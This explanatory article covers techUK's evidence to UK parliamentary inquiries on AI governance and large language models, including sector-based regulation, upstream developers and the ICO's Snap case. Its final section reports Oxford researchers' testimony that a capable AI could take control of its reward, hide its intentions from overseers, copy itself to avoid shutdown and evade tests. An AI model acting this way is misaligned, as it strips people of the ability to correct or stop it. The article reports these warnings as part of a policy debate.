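# techUK's evidence to UK parliamentary inquiries on AI governance and large language models

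## techUK, the two inquiries and the evidence it gave

techUK is the largest trade association of the United Kingdom's technology industry. In 2022 and 2023 it gave evidence to two parliamentary inquiries on artificial intelligence (AI). One, in the House of Commons, dealt with the governance of AI in general. The other, in the House of Lords, dealt with large language models (LLMs), the models that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

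The government at the time planned for existing regulators, such as those for medicines, banking and broadcasting, to deal with AI in their own fields, without a dedicated AI regulator or, at first, an AI law. The question was whether they could manage this with enough money and some coordination, or whether the country needed a new regulator or a statute. techUK supported the government's plan, with conditions.

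### Members and money

According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Katherine Holden, then techUK's head of data analytics, AI and digital identity, told peers on 17 October 2023 that the association had around 1,000 members, from FTSE 100 companies to start-ups, and that around two-thirds were small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, usually defined as firms with fewer than 250 staff). techUK's current membership brochure (techUK, 2026) claims over 1,100 members, including over 700 SMEs, which is nearly the same proportion. These are the association's own figures and are somewhat imprecise, since the chief executive's profile on techUK's *Our board* page gives "more than 600" small and growing firms.

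Any company that provides a digital product or service can be a full member, and law firms, consultancies and accountants can join as affiliates. Most members therefore do not build large AI models, but some of the biggest builders do belong. In a January 2026 announcement about AI training, techUK (2026) named Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as members. The announcement came three years after the hearings, but there is earlier evidence for Microsoft, because one of its government affairs managers sat on the data and AI committee that techUK announced in 2020. The present committee, formed in August 2024, steers techUK's AI work and chooses which issues it takes up. techUK (2024) lists its members, who include people from Microsoft, Amazon UK, IBM, NVIDIA and Huawei, as well as law firms, small consultancies and the drug company GSK. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear on that list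 or in the 2026 announcement, so it is unclear whether they are members of techUK.

The mix matters because the members do not all want the same thing from regulation. They include both upstream developers, which make foundation models (general-purpose AI models, such as LLMs), and companies that build their own products on those models. If a hospital supplier builds a triage tool on another firm's model and the tool fails, someone has to take responsibility, and a rule that puts more of the burden on the upstream developer leaves less of it with the supplier.

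techUK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* record that it is a company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders. It charges members a fee, sells sponsorship packages, rents out meeting rooms and runs a software escrow service, in which it holds a program's source code as a neutral party and releases it to the customer only on agreed legal terms. A count of members does not show how much of the income comes from large firms, or whose view prevails when members differ. The board in 2026 included executives from BT, Intel, Salesforce, SAP and Accenture, as well as the heads of some quite small companies.

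techUK is open about what members get for their subscriptions. On techUK's *Become a Member* page it offers regular dialogue with government "to influence policy in your sector's favour". There is nothing improper in this; it is what trade associations are for. It is also why legislators who listen to them worry about regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the companies they govern, to those companies' advantage. In its brochure techUK counts 47 engagements with ministers and 283 meetings with civil servants in 2025 alone. Against that volume of private contact, a couple of committee hearings are a small thing, but they come with a public transcript.

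### What a select committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that takes evidence on a subject and publishes recommendations. Most Commons committees scrutinise a government department. The one relevant here, the Science and Technology Committee, became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, after the government created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee examines that department's spending, administration and policy. Lords committees, such as the Communications and Digital Committee, cover subjects instead.

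Committees can call for witnesses and documents, but they cannot pass laws, give orders to regulators or spend public money on their own recommendations. The government owes them a reply, by convention within two months, but need not accept anything in the report. The reply can take longer. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* page dates the Commons committee's interim report to 31 August 2023 and the publication of the government's response to 16 November, eleven weeks later.

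Inquiries take written and oral evidence, and the two should be read differently. Written evidence is a document sent to an inquiry, normally in answer to questions the committee has published. Anyone may send one, and an organisation such as techUK has time to consult its members and settle its wording. Oral evidence is a witness's answers to committee members' questions at a transcribed hearing. The committee picks the witnesses and the subjects, so a witness who never mentions a topic may simply not have been asked about it. However, committee members can press a witness on a weak point.

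### The proposals in dispute

The government set out its plan in two stages, starting with a policy paper on 18 July 2022 that described its preferred approach to regulating AI. The paper had no fixed definition of AI and worked from two characteristics, adaptiveness and autonomy. An adaptive system learns from data and does not just follow rules that a programmer wrote, and an autonomous one can act without a person directing each step. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told MPs that this "seemed about right". The paper also had six principles, which existing regulators would interpret for their own fields, at first without a new statute.

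The government invited comments, and techUK sent its own that September. At that point, as techUK (2022) noted, a full white paper was due by the end of the year. It came out on 29 March 2023 under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and is the document that everyone in the later debate means by the AI White Paper. The six principles had become five:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and those responsible should keep checking for risks.
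- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI and, in as much detail as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should answer for a system at each stage of its life.
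- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Regulators were to apply the principles within their existing powers. Under this sector-based approach, the regulators that already cover each field regulate AI according to its use, and there is no single AI regulator. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, gave the Lords the example of an LLM that writes poetry and one that recommends medical treatment, which carry different risks. Under the White Paper, the second would concern the health regulators, whatever the underlying model.

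Ostmann also pointed out that some existing regulators are not confined to one sector. The Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, work across the whole economy. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the choice was therefore between using existing regulators and setting up something new.

Holden put the number of UK regulators at more than 95, and somebody would have to keep their readings of the five principles consistent. Four of the larger ones, the competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct regulators, already coordinated through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). For the rest, the government proposed a central function, a body or team that would coordinate regulators, monitor risks across the economy and look for gaps that no regulator covered. It would initially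 sit inside government. It would also evaluate whether the framework worked, scan for new developments, support test environments for new products, educate businesses and the public, and keep the British rules compatible with those of other countries.

None of this was law, but the government expected to introduce a due regard duty after a trial period, when Parliament had time. The duty would legally oblige regulators to consider the principles properly, though they could still decide that other factors mattered more. The government also left open the option of dropping the duty if regulators applied the principles well enough without it.

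The White Paper's positions on AI assurance and foundation models also matter for what techUK and others later argued. AI assurance means testing, auditing and certification that show whether an AI system meets stated requirements. The government hoped that assurance and technical standards would together achieve much of what detailed rules achieve elsewhere. ChatGPT had been public for four months when the White Paper appeared, and the government judged it premature to regulate foundation models specifically.

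### The record

The Commons inquiry opened on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before the release of ChatGPT. techUK sent in a written submission (parliamentary reference GAI0045). It is one of many, and the committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), takes about four pages to list the written evidence published by then.

Holden gave evidence by video on 25 January 2023, after a late change of plan. It was the inquiry's first public hearing, and the chair, Greg Clark, opened it by saying that he had asked ChatGPT for three questions a select committee might ask, and that the results were uncannily close to the committee's own. Osborne and Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, gave evidence in the first half of the morning. Holden shared the second panel with Manish Patel, whose company Jiva.ai makes AI tools for healthcare. Patel answered the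 first fourteen questions, nearly all on medicine. Holden was first asked what excited her about AI in the British economy, and she gave the example of Ocado, an online grocer and techUK member. During the pandemic, Ocado had used an algorithm to work out that dropping bottled water would free enough van space to serve 6,000 more customers a week.

When Holden spoke to MPs, the White Paper was still two months away and the current proposals were those of July 2022, so her evidence that day cannot be treated as a judgement on the White Paper. Four weeks later, three larger companies, Google, BT and Microsoft, gave evidence to the committee on their own behalf, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 22 February. All three are on techUK's 2026 list of members.

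The Lords inquiry was narrower and quicker. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page, it examined what needed to happen over the next one to three years for the UK to respond to the opportunities and risks of these models. The deadline for written evidence was 5 September 2023. Holden appeared on 17 October, on a panel the committee had convened to examine the White Paper, which had been published nearly seven months earlier. She appeared with Ostmann and with Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on making AI and data serve people and society through research.

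techUK gave only oral evidence to this second inquiry, according to the witness list in the committee's report. In the transcript, Holden reminded peers of what techUK had written "in our response" about the skills the central function would need. She was discussing the White Paper, on which the government had held a public consultation, so she most likely meant techUK's reply to that consultation rather than written evidence to the inquiry.

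Before questioning began, Lord Kamall declared to the Communications and Digital Committee that he had previously worked with techUK as a member of its Brexit advisory panel. Members of either House must disclose such connections, and may take part once they have. He then opened the session by asking all three witnesses the central question of the debate, whether individual sector regulators would handle LLMs better than a single statutory AI regulator. His work with techUK was over and concerned Brexit, so it gives little reason to be suspicious of the exchange that followed.

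techUK spoke to Parliament about AI on other occasions. Neil Ross, its associate director for policy, gave evidence on 12 July 2023 to a Commons inquiry on regulation after Brexit, where he argued for departing from EU rules only when the UK gained by it, as the European Scrutiny Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows. In January 2024 its defence programme sent the Commons Defence Committee a written submission on AI in the armed forces, which techUK (2024) summarised under the headings of funding, workforce, data and standards. More recently techUK has published a response to a Lords report on AI and copyright, but that is a reply to a finished report and not evidence to an inquiry.

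On 13 June 2023 techUK's deputy chief executive, Anthony Walker, also spoke about the White Paper in a Commons committee room. The all-party parliamentary group on AI, not a select committee, hosted the meeting, although Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) calls it an evidence meeting. The group is an informal body of interested MPs and peers with none of a select committee's powers, and the government does not have to reply to it. One of its two chairs, Stephen Metcalfe, also sat on the Commons committee that had questioned Holden in January, and had declared his role as chair there.

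## techUK's case for regulating AI through existing regulators

techUK had settled most of its view before either inquiry began. In March 2022, seven months before the Commons inquiry opened, it made four recommendations for the White Paper that the government was then preparing. That document, techUK's *Governance for an AI future* (2022), and Holden's answers at the two hearings are enough to reconstruct the argument. The paper is older than techUK's written submission to the Commons (GAI0045), which may have put some points differently.

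### The argument

techUK based its argument on the variety of AI, which it called a general class of software. Software that plans deliveries poses very different risks from software that reads cancer scans, even if the two use similar techniques. techUK gave supply chains and business pricing as examples of low-risk uses, where heavy reporting duties could discourage companies from using AI at all. It wanted requirements to rise with the severity and likelihood of harm, including physical and psychological harm, infringements of fundamental rights and damage to the environment. Pricing is a debatable example, since a pricing algorithm can treat customers unfairly or help competitors keep prices high. But that rather supports techUK's argument, because the algorithm's risk depends on how it is used.

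If harm depends on use, the best people to regulate AI are those who know its uses, and many of them already work for regulators. Holden told the Science and Technology Committee that regulators understand how companies in their sectors deploy AI, what can go wrong and which rules already apply. Medicine is probably the strongest example. Patel, the other witness on her panel, explained that an AI diagnostic has to go through the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), with clinical trials, before the NHS will use it. He also described a system that seemed to detect breast cancer very accurately until an analysis showed that it was relying on one corner of the image, where the result was written. Guarding against such mistakes takes people who know about scans and trials. A single AI regulator could hire some, but it would also need experts in banking, energy, broadcasting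 and every other sector, and many of them would duplicate the work of existing regulators.

techUK's paper also pointed out that existing laws, such as the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018, bind organisations whether or not they use AI. By October 2023 Holden could give the Communications and Digital Committee a new example. The Information Commissioner's Office had issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its generative AI chatbot, without needing an AI statute. techUK took a similar position in its reply to the financial regulators' questions about AI. It accepted that a definition of AI might be useful for guidance but opposed using one to write AI-specific rules.

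techUK also saw this approach as faster. Holden told MPs that once the White Paper was out, the government could bring the regulators together and "start tomorrow", whereas an AI law would have to go through Parliament. The Online Safety Bill is a useful comparison. Her colleague Neil Ross told the European Scrutiny Committee in July 2023 that Ofcom, the communications regulator, would have to write about 40 pieces of guidance for it, and that the new regime would probably not start until 2025, long after ministers first thought of it.

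The existing regulators also took time to start. The White Paper came out in March 2023. Thirteen months later, on 30 April 2024, 12 regulators published their strategic plans for AI at the Secretary of State's request, as techUK noted at the time. This was still quicker than the online safety regime, and existing law applied in the meantime, including to Snap.

Finally, techUK argued that flexible rules remain useful longer than fixed ones. Regulators can apply a principle such as fairness to products nobody had thought of when the government wrote it, while a statutory list of dangerous uses covers only those its drafters foresaw. This is true, but principles remain useful partly because they are vague, and a company that wants to know whether its product is legal may prefer a list. techUK's members wanted certainty as well as flexibility. The 2022 paper called for tiers of risk "with clearly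 defined categories and criteria", subject to regular review, which is closer to a list than Holden's later evidence might suggest.

The paper also asked the government to divide responsibility among everyone involved in an AI system, from the people who plan and build it to those who buy, use and monitor it. It argued that rules focused on developers would place an undue burden on them, since they cannot guarantee that customers will use a product as intended. It said this was especially true of general-purpose models, because their developers cannot predict what others will build on them. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits techUK's largest members more than its smaller ones.

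### The conditions

techUK did not claim that the regulators could manage as they were. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Holden in January 2023 what the White Paper should contain, she named four things: enough capacity at the regulators, formal structures to coordinate them, an effective market in AI assurance, and compatibility with other countries' rules.

Patel agreed with her about capacity. He said the regulators he dealt with had the expertise but too few people and resources. He did not want the MHRA to grow to 1,000 staff and thought it could rely more on the universities. techUK's *Five urgent actions needed on AI by UK Government* similarly suggested a forum in which experts on AI ethics would educate and support regulators. By October Holden was blunter about the need for money and hoped to see it in that autumn's Budget. She told peers that some of the regulators had not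 yet thought about what AI meant for their remits.

Coordination mattered most to small companies. Holden said they faced a lot of overlapping guidance, regulation and standards, with gaps in between, and lacked the staff to make sense of it. She asked for a map of the whole framework showing these overlaps and gaps, and for something like an expanded DRCF to act on it. techUK wanted other regulators to cooperate as the DRCF's members did.

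AI assurance would reduce regulators' work, since a company with a credible certificate needs less checking. The 2022 paper suggested different levels of assurance for different levels of risk, perhaps with outside auditors, and compulsory assessment only for high-risk systems. It compared this with cyber security, where providers of essential services already had to complete risk assessments. Holden also recommended that the UK government watch AI Verify, a Singaporean government toolkit that lets companies show, through technical tests and process checks, that they use AI responsibly.

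techUK wanted industry to help to decide the baseline requirements for assurance, and it has since acquired a formal role in the area. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, which dates from June 2026, it is to lead the industry advisory group of an AI assurance consortium under a plan by the science and technology department. Companies know their systems better than anyone, so it would be foolish to design tests without them. But they also have an interest in tests that they can pass, and somebody else needs the final say.

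By October 2023 the White Paper had proposed the central function, so Holden added a good deal to these conditions. She wanted the function to be well funded and to have a wide range of experts, including auditors, lawyers, ethicists, security specialists and people who had deployed AI. Because such people are scarce, she suggested secondments, placements and rotating seats. She thought the function should first prioritise practical guidance on the five principles and a common framework for deciding what counts as high-risk AI. If each regulator had its own definition, a company that sold the same product to hospitals and banks could find it classed as high-risk for one and not the other.

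That could happen for good reasons. If risk depends on use, the answers should differ when the uses do. techUK's position makes sense if the common framework consists of shared tests, such as how severe and how likely a harm is, which each regulator applies to its own field. If the centre instead decides which products are high-risk, the position makes less sense, because the centre is then doing the regulators' job.

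In her most ambitious request, Holden said techUK's members wanted the central function to be "meaningfully independent" of ministers and the political cycle, and to report almost directly to Parliament. A general election was approaching, and companies did not want the function's work to change with each new minister. Ostmann told peers that regulators had made the same point strongly when the Turing Institute interviewed them.

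An independent body needs a legal basis, and Holden acknowledged that setting one up by statute would take more resources and parliamentary time. This conflicts with the claim that the British approach could begin without waiting for a law, unless regulators start under their existing powers while Parliament creates the body. By October 2023 techUK was asking for a new public body and, in effect, for some legislation, although the body would coordinate regulators rather than regulate companies itself.

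It would also cost money. When Baroness Featherstone asked how much, Holden accepted Birtwistle's rough estimate of tens of millions of pounds a year, which he said is what comparable regulators receive. techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI* later reported a central function inside government and a £10 million fund for regulators' tools and research.

### Live facial recognition

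Holden used live facial recognition as her one worked example to show MPs how regulators would coordinate. The technology compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the operator is looking for. She limited the example to police use, which she thought raised enough ethical issues for one discussion.

First, somebody would have to oversee the map of existing rules and notice the gap. Holden suggested the Office for AI, which was then the government's AI policy unit. It would convene a small working group within something like the expanded DRCF. The group would include the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the Information Commissioner's Office, probably the Home Office and any other regulator whose work the technology affected. One of the regulators might take the lead on that application, and the group would work out how to close the gap. Holden admitted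 that this would take some trial and error.

If the gap concerned whom the police may put on the list, the Information Commissioner's Office could explain what data protection law requires, and the group could agree joint guidance. But if its members decided that the police should need a judge's permission, they could not impose that themselves. They would have to ask for new legislation from the Home Office, which is responsible for policing and would already be sitting in the group. The group could therefore find a gap and settle who deals with it, but filling it may still take an Act of Parliament. Holden told MPs that there might be future regulation in this area.

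Some years later the government came to favour a specific legal framework. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on new legislation for the use of facial recognition and similar technologies in law enforcement, and asked about a new body to oversee it. This is evidence against the idea that existing law and regulators were enough for this use, but it is consistent with regulating AI by use, because the proposal covers only one kind of technology in one setting.

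MPs were divided about facial recognition. Stephen Metcalfe said it might help find an abducted child in a football crowd. Butler was more worried about mistakes, and cited Randall Reid, an American who spent almost a week in jail for a robbery he had been nowhere near. Holden agreed that nobody should use the technology in that way and said its proper uses were narrow. She also said that Europe had mostly a full ban, which might rule out searches for missing children, but the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act made an exception for those searches.

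### The comparison with the EU

The EU AI Act was still a draft when Holden gave evidence. She described it to MPs as centralised and hard-line, and objected that it regulated a definition of AI while the UK was looking at regulating outcomes. She also disliked its static list of high-risk applications, which would need constant updating. These two objections do not fit together very well, because a law that lists high-risk applications also regulates AI by its use. The main difference is that under the Act legislators decide in advance which uses are dangerous, while under the UK approach regulators decide as cases come up.

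Her best evidence for the British approach came in October 2023, when she told peers that the arrival of generative AI had led to "a lot of scrambling around" in the EU to update its draft law. This is a real drawback of writing detailed law about a technology that changes quickly. However, a statute can give somebody the power to amend a list it contains.

Holden also told MPs that the UK could not ignore the EU. Many of techUK's members sell there, and the Act would apply to any AI system whose output people use in the EU, wherever the provider is. She therefore wanted some alignment between the two sets of rules, but she also recommended a "very pro-innovation" British approach that would attract companies. Butler told her this was a bit of a contradiction. Holden replied that she was not completely against the EU's approach, that it was simply different, and that it would take time to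 see who had taken the better stance.

Ross told the European Scrutiny Committee that techUK wanted "divergence for advantage" and "convergence for convenience". He saw no reason for the UK to have its own version of the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European standards, because a shared mark lets goods move freely. He thought it was most worthwhile to differ on data and AI. His example was a data protection bill then before Parliament, which in his view kept citizens' core rights under the EU-derived rules but gave companies more flexible ways to respect them. He thought a company could start in the UK under the lighter rules and then move up to the European ones fairly easily.

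So it is consistent to want similar protections but different regulatory arrangements. The advantage of lighter British rules is limited, however, because a company that sells AI in the EU has to meet the EU's rules anyway and would save little on those sales. Companies that sell only in the UK gain most, at least until they start to export.

Ross also weakened the claim that lighter rules would bring companies to Britain. He said that regulation was a small part of companies' decisions about where to invest, alongside skills, infrastructure, access to markets and tax. He said London had done well in AI largely because of its talent and universities. When Birtwistle disagreed and stressed the importance of credible regulation, Ross replied that he did not mean to diminish its role. He thought the UK's approach to AI was better than the EU's, but again said that regulators must have the resources.

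Ross recalled that ministers, when consulting on the data protection bill, had asked whether to remove people's right to have an automated decision reviewed. techUK and the industry argued for keeping it, because people without redress would lose faith in these systems and companies would then have fewer customers for them. This commercial motive makes their position more believable.

### Ten per cent of GDP

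Holden began her evidence by telling MPs that techUK expected AI to make the UK's GDP 10% larger by the end of 2030. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, called this "quite a remarkable claim". A 10% gain over eight years requires about 1.2 percentage points of extra growth each year. Bell said the country had long struggled to grow by much more than 1.5% a year, so growth would have to reach about 2.7% and stay there until the end of the decade.

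He also asked how much of recent growth had come from AI, and Holden had no figure. She said that the 10% figure came from research done for the government, and that quick wins were available if the UK got governance right. Even if AI does add 10% to GDP, techUK would need separate evidence that existing regulators will deliver the gain and a single AI regulator would not.

The number most likely comes from PwC, the accounting and consulting firm. BetaNews' *AI could boost UK's GDP by 10 percent by 2030* reported a PwC study that put the gain at around 10%, or about £232 billion. PwC published the study in 2017, so the gain was spread over thirteen years, at about 0.8% a year, which is less extreme than the claim sounded at the hearing. A good part of that growth should still have arrived by 2023, so Bell was right to ask about recent growth. According to BetaNews, PwC expected most of the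 gain to come from higher consumer demand, driven by more choice, more personalised products and lower prices, and a smaller share to come from productivity. Holden, however, had told MPs that for most of techUK's members the benefits were mainly productivity and smoother operations.

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked her to write in about the origin of the figure and AI's contribution so far, and she agreed. UK Parliament lists two letters with the inquiry, both between the committee and the Secretary of State. The list is incomplete, though. It omits *Correspondence from the Information Commissioner’s Office in relation to further evidence requested* (2023), a follow-up letter that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published for the same inquiry. techUK may well have sent its letter, but it does not appear with the inquiry's other papers.

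techUK went on using the estimate. In a paper addressed to Rachel Reeves, who became Chancellor in July 2024, techUK wrote that AI alone could raise GDP by "up to 10.3%" by 2030. A newer PwC study is much more modest. It covers 15 technologies and appears in GO-Science's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK*, from the Government Office for Science. As techUK (2025) reported, PwC now expects the adoption of AI and machine learning to add 2.98% to GDP, or £79.3 billion, by 2035. The two studies may not measure quite the same thing, but the newer figure is less than a third of the old one and comes five years later.

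## Where other witnesses disagreed with techUK

Neither witness who appeared beside Holden at the Lords hearing asked for a single AI regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Communications and Digital Committee that regulating AI as close as possible to where people use it had many advantages, because its effects depend so much on context. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute broadly welcomed the White Paper and thought its reasoning still held for LLMs. Both also wanted regulators to have more money and to coordinate better.

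Birtwistle was much less confident than Holden that the plan would work. He said the conditions for success were demanding, and that research his institute published that summer strongly suggested the UK did not meet them. For example, no regulator existed to apply the White Paper's principles to recruitment and employment, or to the central government offices that run taxes and benefits. Extra funding for existing regulators would not by itself fill these gaps.

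Bean, Kirk and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute took a similar view in *written evidence (LLM0074)*. They preferred regulation through existing bodies in theory, because the harms from LLMs are so varied and the technology changes so fast, but they saw little sign that the government had thought seriously about how to make it work. They suggested giving the DRCF statutory powers to settle disputes between regulators, and charging an AI fee to fund regulators' work, as a data protection fee already helps to fund the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

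### Upstream developers

Birtwistle objected mainly that the White Paper dealt mostly with the use of AI, while many of the risks come from upstream developers' decisions. He expected a small number of companies, probably based outside the UK, to supply the models underneath a core part of the digital economy. A mistake by one of these companies can spread to every product that others build on its model.

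He gave the example of the medicines regulator, the MHRA, which is better placed than most regulators. It checks medical devices before they go on sale, so it can ask about everything inside them, including a foundation model. If a company builds a diagnostic tool on a foundation model that turns out to be less accurate for one ethnic group, the MHRA can withhold approval and tell the model's developer that the model must not discriminate when it is part of a medical device.

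The developer might then correct the whole model. But it might instead supply a corrected version for medical use only, or the device maker might add its own correction. Either would satisfy the MHRA, which has legal authority only over medical products and could not order the developer to fix the model for other users. A bank and a recruitment firm using the same model would still have the fault. The bank's regulator would have to discover it again, and the recruitment firm has no sector regulator.

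Many regulators have no power over the developer. Ostmann explained that the Financial Conduct Authority's powers usually cover only the financial companies it supervises, which often use AI systems that somebody else developed. A bank remains responsible for its customer service chatbot, but it may struggle to find out how the developer trained the underlying model. The competition and data protection regulators can deal with developers directly, but only on competition, consumer and data protection matters. Ostmann therefore thought that developers might need, at the very least, legal duties of transparency or reporting, and pointed to a similar proposal in the draft EU AI Act.

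Holden answered that the central function could look at the whole supply chain, work out where a problem lay and decide which regulator should handle it. She also wanted more AI assurance along the chain, to find problems sooner. In the medical example, the central function could warn the bank's regulator about the fault, and an audit might have found it before anyone bought the model. But neither could make the developer correct it. The central function would have no power over companies. Customers could refuse to buy a model without a certificate, but that is a weak threat if there are only a few suppliers.

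The disagreement was narrower than it may sound. Holden said she agreed completely with Ostmann that registries, auditing and standards are important, just after Ostmann had mentioned a proposal to make companies register their LLMs in a central database. Birtwistle had not decided who should oversee developers. He wanted the voluntary commitments expected at that November's AI safety summit to become the basis of a legal framework "in due course". He also accepted part of techUK's argument that developers cannot foresee everything, since customers can retrain a model in ways that hide later risks from its developer. That is a good reason not to blame developers for every misuse, but it does not excuse faults already in the model at release.

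techUK's preference for regulating use was typical of the larger companies. Hugh Milward of Microsoft told the Science and Technology Committee in February 2023 that the same recognition technology can find a cancer in a scan, a missing child or a military target, so restricting the technology itself would lose the good uses along with the bad. He added that the UK cannot control how China develops AI but can control how people use it in Britain. Jen Gennai of Google also favoured principles applied across different sectors, and said that existing law on privacy and discrimination already covered a lot. Milward was harsher than Holden about the EU, which he called a model of "how not to do it". Adrian Joseph of BT thought some of the EU's approach was worth a look.

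Microsoft had a commercial reason to take this view. It had invested billions in OpenAI, and rules on use fall mainly on the customers who build Microsoft's products into their own services. Milward compared those products to Lego blocks. But he came quite close to Birtwistle's argument when he said that social media companies could never solve their problems with content moderators alone, and that an algorithm's design mattered as well as its use.

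### Regulators' powers and the Snap case

Holden told peers that, after consulting techUK's members, she believed many regulators already had enough powers to oversee LLMs, even if they lacked the capacity. She did not rule out new powers, but first she wanted an in-depth review, probably a central one, of which risks were new and how far existing rules dealt with them. She suggested that the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team then working on the safety of the most advanced models, could do much of the research.

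Birtwistle replied that this was true of perhaps five or six regulators, mostly the digital ones, and that dozens of others lacked such powers. He said even Ofcom was at least half a dozen regulators in one body, with different powers in each field. Ostmann had similarly said earlier in the hearing that only some regulators can write their own rules, that some have little power to demand information, and that some have to go to court to enforce anything, which slows them down.

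Holden's examples, the competition regulator and the ICO, are very likely among Birtwistle's five or six, so they do not contradict him. But Birtwistle's figure was only a rough estimate, and some of the other regulators may rarely have to deal with an LLM. The important question is whether the regulators that do can act. Nobody at the hearing went through them one by one, which is a point in favour of Holden's review, though Birtwistle noted that a government team was already doing some of that work.

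He also thought the proposed due regard duty was too weak, and said some regulators would admit in private that they doubted it would affect their decisions. He suggested requiring regulators to report to Parliament and setting objectives to measure their progress against.

Holden's best evidence was the ICO's action against Snap, which was 11 days old when she cited it. Snap had added a chatbot, My AI, to Snapchat for paying subscribers in February 2023 and for all UK users in April. Data protection law requires companies to assess the risks before using personal data in ways likely to be high-risk. The ICO had provisionally found Snap's assessment inadequate, particularly on the risks to children aged 13 to 17 (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw the chatbot from UK users until it produced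 a proper assessment. But the ICO warned against concluding yet that Snap had broken the law.

The ICO did not issue a final notice. According to its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap submitted a fifth and much more detailed version of its assessment on 22 November 2023, and in May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with the law. The ICO also dropped an allegation that Snap should have consulted it before the launch. All four earlier versions had recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which would have made consultation compulsory. Snap said this was a mistake and that it had judged the risk to be medium. The ICO accepted the explanation, but remarked that Snap had repeated an important error four times in a process the company called rigorous.

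The case gives Holden's argument reasonable support. Snap declined to share its assessment when the ICO asked informally, but handed it over after the ICO used its legal power to demand it. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO credited its investigation with prompting Snap's more thorough review and called the case "a warning shot for industry". But My AI had been available for almost nine months before Snap produced an assessment that satisfied the regulator. The decision also covered only the risk assessment and the duty to consult. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI*, said it was not an unequivocal "all clear". And since the ICO is one of the better-equipped regulators, its success is weak evidence of how the dozens of regulators that worried Birtwistle would do.

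My AI also illustrates the upstream problem, because it ran on a model from OpenAI. The ICO directed its case at Snap, which it held solely responsible for deciding how and why to use the personal data. Snap itself gave the model instructions, checked the answers against a list of terms before users saw them, and responded to some sensitive questions with vetted information. This supports techUK's view that the company deploying a model can control many of its risks. But Snap's filters did not protect people who used OpenAI's model through other products.

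Birtwistle still saw most of the same gaps two years later. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025) that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". He said there were very few rules on its development outside safety fields such as medicine, and still no regulator for recruitment.

### AI beyond human control

The most serious warnings came from Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, the Oxford researchers who gave evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee just before Holden in January 2023. Cohen told the committee that AI which could do almost any task better than people might kill everyone. He compared the way developers train AI to training a dog with treats. He said the dog obeys as long as that is the only way to get a treat, but it can help itself if it finds the treat cupboard, and a bear would probably just take the bag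 of treats.

Cohen said that a sufficiently capable AI could secure its reward by taking control of the process that gives it, and would then use all the energy it could get to keep that control. When Stephen Metcalfe suggested pulling the plug, Cohen answered that an AI much smarter than people would avoid raising suspicion while they could still unplug it, and might first copy itself to another machine. Because such an AI would avoid suspicion, he did not expect tests to give much warning of a catastrophe.

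He thought the danger came from one class of AI, agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. He wanted national and international rules against the dangerous designs, but not against systems that only make predictions or imitate people. The rules would apply to the algorithm that produced a model, so regulators would not have to understand how the finished model works inside.

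Osborne also found the bleak scenario realistic and worried about a race, both between the US and China and between technology companies. He said Google had announced it would accept more risk in its releases because of competition from OpenAI. He wanted governments to take precautions and gain as much time as they could, and saw the control of nuclear weapons as a hopeful precedent.

When Metcalfe asked Holden how regulation could prevent a dystopian future, she recommended more capacity and coherence among the existing regulators, citing live facial recognition as an example. Her answer is sensible for police cameras but does not address the problem Cohen raised. Sector regulators mostly supervise AI in use, while the AI he described could be dangerous before its developer sold it to anyone. Giving them more staff would not change that, nor would it slow a race between American and Chinese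 companies. Patel, who sat on Holden's panel, went a little further and said that AI approaching human intelligence needed more rigorous regulation, provided that the rules did not stifle research.

No MP asked Holden about Cohen's proposal. By October she was telling peers that global standards were fundamental, and she relayed a comparison with climate change, where one country's efforts achieve little unless others join in. Osborne accepted regulation by use. He told MPs that authorities should judge AI application by application, which suits problems such as bias. A country could do this through its existing regulators and still have separate rules for the most dangerous designs.

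Other witnesses doubted that the danger was real or near. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the Communications and Digital Committee that AI would not wipe out humanity in our lifetimes and that regulating facial recognition was more important. Gennai told the Science and Technology Committee that she was less worried about AI getting out of control because humans set its objectives. Osborne had already given MPs a reason to doubt that human-set objectives would keep AI under control. In Paris in 1908, he said, people rewarded a dog with steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and the dog started pushing children in so that it could rescue them.

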